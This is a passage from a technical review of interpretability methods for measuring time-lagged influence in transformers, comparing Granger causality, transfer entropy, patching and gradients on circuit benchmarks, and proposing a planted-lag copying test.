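> hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the feature's new activation at token t, and hⱼ(t) is the running value that the decoder uses. With λ = 0.9, half of the running value is gone after about 7 tokens, and with λ = 0.99, after about 69. Most features were fast, and a few were very slow. λ does not measure causal memory in the transformer, because the recursion is part of the SAE. On fixed text, deleting the feature at one token would not lower it in the same layer at the next. Luo and colleagues report that slow features causally affected a model's judgements when it monitored long texts for malicious instructions. This is evidence that the features influence the output, which they can do without influencing later tokens in the same layer.

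Persistence also makes chance correlations look significant. If two unrelated series each keep a fraction φ of their last value, the variance of their sample correlation is larger than for independent values by a factor of about

> (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

For φ = 0.99, the factor is about 100, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides about as much evidence as 10 independent observations, and unrelated features will often have correlations of 0.3 or more. Including the target's past in the regression corrects for this if a few lags describe the persistence well. A few lags may not be enough when a topic lasts the whole document.

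Subtracting each document's average activation, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did in one analysis, removes the constant part of the topic. But this average includes tokens after the reading position, so it can leak information about later tokens into a test of prediction. Averaging only over earlier tokens avoids the leak, though this average is noisy near the start of a text.

### Changing dynamics and high dimension

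Fitting one set of lagged coefficients to a whole corpus assumes that the same relationships hold throughout. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that they did not in two pretrained models. The correlation between activations at a given lag depended on the position in the text, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position. An artificial series with constant statistics showed neither pattern. Projecting an activation onto those at the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of its variance, so there may be little variance left for any single source to predict.

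A further mismatch arises because attention heads often choose a position by its content, not its distance. Suppose a head always reads the subject of the sentence, with an effect of 0.8 on the target, and the subject is equally likely to be at any distance from 1 to 20 tokens. If the feature values at different positions are independent, a fixed-lag regression gives a coefficient of 0.8 / 20 = 0.04 at each lag. Max-pooling over the lags then gives about 0.04, although the true effect is 0.8. Matching sources by their role in the sentence, as Haklay and colleagues did with spans, would avoid this dilution.

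B is also very large, with about 189 million coefficients for 3,072 features and 20 lags. Testing each at the 1% level would produce about 1.9 million false links if every true coefficient were zero. Estimates for rare features are fragile. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 10,000, they are expected to coincide only 0.5 times at any particular lag in a corpus of 50 million tokens, so a few repeated documents could create a strong link between them.

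Penalizing non-zero coefficients reduces the number of links, but when several sources are correlated, the penalty may keep one of them almost arbitrarily. Estimating transfer entropy conditional on thousands of features is even harder, because it requires a probability distribution over all of them.

### Layer depth as time

Other proposals follow the computation upwards. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, part of an online catalogue of interpretability methods, treats a component in a lower layer as the past of one in a higher layer. It defines transfer entropy as

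> T(X → Y) = I(Y; X | all other components that could influence Y)

The procedure estimates this for every pair on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the links that appear in most of them. This step, called stability selection, removes links that depend on a few unusual examples, but not links caused by a common driver, because the driver's effect is present in every subsample. The page therefore recommends the method for finding candidate links, which the analyst should then check by activation patching.

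Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* gives a simpler test for attention heads. It checks whether adding head i in layer l improves the prediction of head j in layer l + k over a prediction from head j in layer l + k − 1 alone. According to the page, shared inputs from the residual stream can produce a false link. Using head j in the previous layer as the target's past also controls for little, because heads with the same number in neighbouring layers have separate weights and no special relationship.

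Each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream, so the state at one layer is easy to predict from the state at the layer before. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti's linear map had an average relative error of 0.190, while predicting no change from one layer to the next had an error of 0.245. Most of the map's apparent success therefore comes from the similarity between adjacent layers. The map could not predict the first step, from the embeddings to layer 1, at all, so the layers do not all follow one rule.

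Treating depth as time has a more basic limitation for measuring delayed influence, because all the states in the series are at one token position and the lag between them is zero tokens. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) treats attention as an outside input to this series, since attention depends on the states at other positions. An analysis that leaves out attention omits a driver of the series, and the only internal route by which earlier tokens can affect it.

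A better design would use both coordinates. The source is h(l, t), the target is a feature y of h(m, t + k) in a higher layer m, and the regression controls for the state at the reading position in the source's layer:

> F(l, m, k) = ln[ var( y | h(l, t + k) ) / var( y | h(l, t + k), h(l, t) ) ]

Each variance is what remains after the regression. Fitting the regressions separately for each k across many texts would give a curve over lags without breaking the layer rule. None of the studies described here uses this design. It would still be vulnerable to common drivers at other positions, and F would still not measure the size of an effect, but the design could indicate which layers and lags to patch.

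### Time-lagged information between heads

A newer application treats each generated token as a time step. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families write 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar to abstract reasoning. At each token, they recorded the length of every attention head's output vector. For each pair of heads, they divided up the information that the two lengths at one token give about the two lengths at the next.

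Some of this information is redundant (either head alone provides it), and some is synergistic (only the two together provide it). Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the redundancy and synergy that persisted from one token to the next, averaged them over all of a head's partners, and ranked the heads by the difference. Synergy was relatively high in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the analysis uses pairs because a decomposition over all the heads at once would be intractable. With pairs, any head outside the pair could be a common driver of the two being measured.

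Unlike Song and colleagues, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues followed the statistics with interventions. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the predictions on fixed text more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered accuracy on maths problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. The ranking therefore identified heads that matter, but the random heads came from the whole model, so the result might partly reflect the importance of the middle layers. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would help rule this out.

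These interventions tested how important heads are, not whether one head influences another at the next token. The measure could not identify such influence either, because it is symmetric in the two heads of a pair and covers only a lag of one token.

### When screening helps

Lagged estimators can still be useful for choosing what to patch, though the closest evidence comes from a method without lags. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded how sharply each head focused its attention in 2,000 examples and grouped heads that tended to be focused at the same time. Xu then removed one group and compared the damage with that from removing each of five random sets of the same size.

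The chosen groups passed this test in all four combinations of two models (Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B) and two kinds of text. In OLMo 1B, for example, removing five heads from the first layer raised the loss on artificial sequences by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from that layer. This example is less convincing because the intact model predicted the right token only 1% of the time. Xu also selected the groups using labels for known types of head, not statistics alone.

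In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, a statistical pattern was 3.05 standard deviations stronger than in random partitions of the data, but removing the corresponding heads improved the model's predictions. Xu points out that heads can be active together because the same upstream source drives them, even if they contribute little to the output.

A screen can save a lot of work even if most of its candidates are false. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible links are real, and the screen keeps 90% of those and 1% of the others. It passes on 900 real links and 9,990 false ones. The share of real links rises from 0.1% to about 8%, and the number of links to test falls by about 99%.

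Lagged estimators often save less work in transformers than in brains, because transformers are easier to intervene on. Mechanistic Validity argues that observational methods avoid testing every pair of components. But one patched run measures a source's total effect on every later state, so n sources take n runs per text, not n², and gradients can be faster still. Lagged estimators are most useful when the analyst has recordings but cannot rerun the model, or wants to search a very large collection of texts for pairs worth testing with path patching.

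The layer rule also provides a check on the screen. On fixed text, any link the estimator finds to a later position in the same or a lower layer is false, and the strength of these false links gives a baseline that links to higher layers should exceed. Exceeding it does not prove influence, because common drivers may be stronger in some layers than in others. Patching a random sample of the rejected links is also worthwhile, because the screen may have rejected a source that has an exact relay.

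## Comparing the measures where the answer is known

Researchers test their methods on models or tasks where they know in advance which components, connections or tokens matter, because in an ordinary language model they don't know the true influence of one state on another.

### Where a known answer can come from

One option is to build a model whose algorithm is known. A programmer writes the algorithm in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a tool called Tracr compiles it into weights. To test measures of delayed influence, the program could copy a value from seven positions back, then do the same with the result. All influence at a lag of 14 tokens would then pass through the intermediate position, and any method that found a direct read at that lag would be wrong.

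Most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, unlike in trained models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same algorithms. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the compiled and the new model, and penalized differences between the two models' outputs. They also swapped the activations of components that should play no role, and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components affected the output.

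The resulting benchmark contains 86 models. The known answers hold for the type of intervention used in training, but when Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, components outside the intended circuit also had effects. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which extends the benchmark, notes that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

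Another option is to build a known lag into the task. If the task is to repeat a random token from 35 positions back and the model succeeds, information must have travelled that far. This works with any trained model, but we still don't know which route the information took or which layers it passed through.

Exact patching can serve as the reference for gradients and other estimates that take little compute. A patched run gives E(k) for the chosen replacement by definition, so any difference between the estimate and the patched result is an error in the estimate.

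### What the circuit benchmarks found

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits (the components and connections that carry out a task) on 16 of their models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, performed best. Attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect accuracy.

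Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more methods on one model with a known circuit and four ordinary models. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one. For ordinary models, they kept only the highest-ranked connections, replaced the rest with activations from an altered text, and measured how far the logit difference moved from that of the full model. They averaged this distance over circuits of many sizes. These are some of the results for the task with Mary and John:

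| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, from the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, from the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

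Exact patching did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. The first explanation is probably incomplete, because using too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, and the score was far below that. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) supports the second explanation. A method that accounts for interactions beat a ranking by exact single-component effects on one summary of all three tests, across 12 combinations of model and task. Exact patching is therefore the right reference for the effect of one replacement, but a poor guide to which components matter as a group.

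*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the same benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did dropping connections whose score changed sign between samples of the data. A method that scores whole paths had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so success on one small model may not carry over to another.

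Neither benchmark scores influence by lag. InterpBench defines its circuits by attention heads and MLPs. MIB's circuit track scores components and connections, so a method could assign the influence to the wrong earlier token without losing points. In MIB's other track, which tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, entrants choose token positions, but the leaderboard combines the results over positions.

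The scores for ordinary models can also rank the worse of two circuits higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, counting a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. For circuits from four discovery methods, a standard score based on KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

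Geng and colleagues also edited the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. When they replaced the excluded signals with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits above the better one in 0.7–16.3% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, the range was 8.4–70.2%. Restoring some of the model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, so the replacements were part of the cause. But their own criterion also relies on replaced activations and may share some of the problem.

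Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a purely statistical method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They used regression to predict each component's activation from the activations of components in earlier layers, with a penalty on non-zero coefficients. On 16 InterpBench models and the task with Mary and John, the resulting circuits were about as accurate as those from integrated gradients and took much less computation. The accuracy measure counts the connections that would have to be added or removed to match the true circuit, so a method that reports few connections can score fairly well when that circuit is small. The regression orders components by layer and contains no token lags, so the result does not validate Granger causality or transfer entropy.

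### A copying task scored at each position

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with a fixed lag. Each text has five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, which appeared 15 tokens before the last one. The paper tests five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varies how common the tokens are.

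Most of the study used one score per connection for all positions together. An additional check calculated a separate attribution score at each position for 75 combinations of model, token frequency and sample. Between 64% and 74% of the total was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Adding the signed scores across positions cancelled 7–13% of their absolute size.

Attribution was exactly zero at every position before the repeated tokens. This is a useful check on the code, since the altered text differed only in the repeated tokens and there was nothing to replace earlier. But the choice of altered text can also hide an influence. The target also scored zero, even though the model has to copy it, so a lag curve from these scores would be zero at the planted lag. To measure that influence, the experimenter has to change the target.

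Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the distribution over positions depended on token frequency. They used cosine similarity to compare the distributions for connections shared by two circuits. The average similarity was 0.981–0.995 for circuits from the same frequency group and 0.978–0.990 for circuits from different groups. Permuting the group labels in all 14,400 permitted ways gave p-values of 0.0011 for the smallest model and 0.0001 for the others. The difference is detectable but tiny, and they did not test whether it affects the model's answers.

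Their results also differ from the benchmarks on which method is best. At equal circuit sizes, integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99%.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system whose wiring is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, while it started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

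The Granger analysis averaged the activity within five regions of the chip and tested for influence between regions while controlling for the others. It correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of calculations. But in Donkey Kong, it falsely indicated influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

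Jonas and Kording did not calculate an error rate or compare the estimated delays with the true ones. Averaging over a region also discards most of the detail, much as reducing an attention head's output to its length does. Because of these limits, the study shows only that the method can report false links and miss real ones in a deterministic system with plentiful data, not how often it would do so in a transformer.

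Interventions were also hard to interpret, because a transistor's causal effect was real but did not reveal its function. Disabling one transistor at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one or two games in the other 385. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialized for a game, so it would be wrong to call one of those 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor".

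Tests of Granger analysis on neural circuits have had mixed results. *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks* (Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues, 2008) concluded that three Granger-based methods together can give a relatively complete picture of a network's causal structure. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes experiments in which the mechanisms that keep a circuit working despite disturbances made Granger analysis fail.

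### Association and intervention for SAE features

Researchers often select SAE features because their activity correlates with a behaviour, then change those features to control the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether the strength of the correlation predicts the effect of the change.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the feature with the strongest statistical score to zero barely changed this probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

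They also proved that recorded activations can show how a model responds only in directions in which the activations vary from text to text. An intervention may go in another direction. For example, if one state always copies another, recordings cannot show which of the two affects the output. The proof covers every statistic calculated from recorded activations and outputs, which would include Granger causality and transfer entropy, though the experiments did not test either.

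The experiments covered four models and 11 tasks. When Guo and colleagues set single features to zero, a gradient estimate correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was one, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as an error.

Many of these errors involved delayed influence. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe missed all or nearly all of the effect for 29–37% of the selected features. Nearly all of these features were never active at the last token, the only position the probe read, and affected the answer from earlier tokens instead. Probes that averaged over positions missed far fewer of these features, but still overestimated the effects overall.

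The gradient estimates closely matched the effects of small changes and remained useful when the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, they were off by more than half for most features.

### The methods side by side

The six groups of methods answer different questions, so a disagreement between two of them need not mean that either is wrong.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Lag resolution | Runs needed for one text | Main failure |
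|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Total effect of replacing a state | One token | Two to save states, then one per source state | Self-repair and duplicate copies hide influence |
| Cache swaps | Effect of chosen keys and values | One token | Two to build the caches, then one per swap | Mismatched entries disrupt the model |
| Path patching | Effect along a chosen group of routes | One token | Two to save states, then at least one per group and reading position | Too many routes, with effects that do not add up |
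| Gradients | Linear approximation to a patching effect | One token, unless averaged over lags | Two forward passes, then one backward pass per reading position | Saturation and cancellation |
| Resampling | Effect of a sentence on the text the model writes next | One sentence | About 100 continuations per sentence | Sampling noise, and removed ideas that return |
| Lagged estimators | Improvement in predicting a later state | One token, but only for newly arriving information | One to record states, repeated over many texts | Common drivers and near-copies |

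No published study seems to have run all six measures on a task with a known lag. The circuit benchmarks compare exact patching with gradients but don't separate token positions. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with attention suppression on texts where the true influence was unknown. No study appears to compare Granger causality or transfer entropy directly with patching in a transformer, or to score cache swaps against a known circuit.

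### A test with a planted lag

A modified copying task could fill part of this gap. Each prompt would have 41 tokens:

| Positions | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five random tokens |
| 6 | The target |
| 7–36 | Random filler, with a decoy at position 26 |
| 37–41 | The first five tokens again |

If the model copies correctly, it predicts the target after position 41, so the planted lag is 35 tokens. The altered text changes only the target, and the output is the original target's logit minus the new target's logit.

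The decoy is a token that always appears with a particular target in the recorded prompts. It predicts the answer perfectly at a lag of 15, but the pairing is arbitrary, so the task doesn't require the model to use it. A lagged estimator will probably find influence at both lags. Replacing only the decoy would show whether the model uses it.

**Placebo positions.** Patching positions 1 to 5 must give exactly zero because their states are the same in both texts, so this only tests the code. To measure how much an irrelevant token can affect the output, the experimenter should also replace a filler token and patch its state. The token just after the target is a poor choice because an attention head may have copied the target there.

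**Random edits of matched size.** For comparison with each real replacement, the experimenter adds a random vector with the same length as h′ − h. If both edits have the same effect, the real replacement may only be disturbing the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two other controls that would fit here: a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions.

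**Correction for many tests.** A patching map involves many tests even for short prompts. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a map of 180 cells, from 12 layers and 15 positions. In the planted-lag task, a 12-layer model has 432 cells from position 6 onwards. Testing each cell at the 5% level would give about 22 false detections if there were no real effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used a cut-off of two standard deviations to select pairs of heads and positions. That cut-off would select about 20 of the 432 cells if they contained only normally distributed noise.

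The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00012. A comparison with 1,000 random edits cannot reach this level, because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues used to select features, is less strict. It sorts the m p-values and finds the largest rank i for which

> p(i) ≤ 0.05 × i / m

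It then accepts the i smallest, which limits the expected share of false detections to 5% under standard assumptions. With 432 cells and 1,000 random edits, it accepts either no cells or at least nine.

A permutation test avoids this difficulty. For each prompt and cell, the experimenter subtracts the effect of one random edit from that of the real replacement. If the two kinds of edit were equivalent, positive and negative differences would be equally likely. The experimenter therefore flips the signs of all the differences for randomly chosen prompts, averages each cell over the prompts, and records the largest average in the map. After 10,000 repetitions, a cell counts as a detection if its original average exceeds 95% of these maxima. This corrects for all 432 tests and allows for correlation between neighbouring cells, without any further runs of the model.

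**Held-out prompts.** Some cells pass a threshold partly because chance inflated their measured effects. The experimenter should therefore select cells on 100 prompts and estimate their effects on another 100 prompts that use new tokens. If ten cells pass the first stage, the second stage needs to correct for only ten tests, which gives a Bonferroni level of 0.005.

The experimenter can then compare each method with exact patching at the planted lag, the decoy and the placebo positions. Repeating the test with 20 and 50 filler tokens moves the planted lag to 25 and 55, and the peak of a valid lag curve should move with it. Path patching also needs a model with a known route, such as the compiled program with two seven-token copies, because the filler may relay the target in an ordinary model. Resampling needs a separate task in which the model writes the intermediate text itself, because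 new continuations would replace the filler and the repeated tokens.
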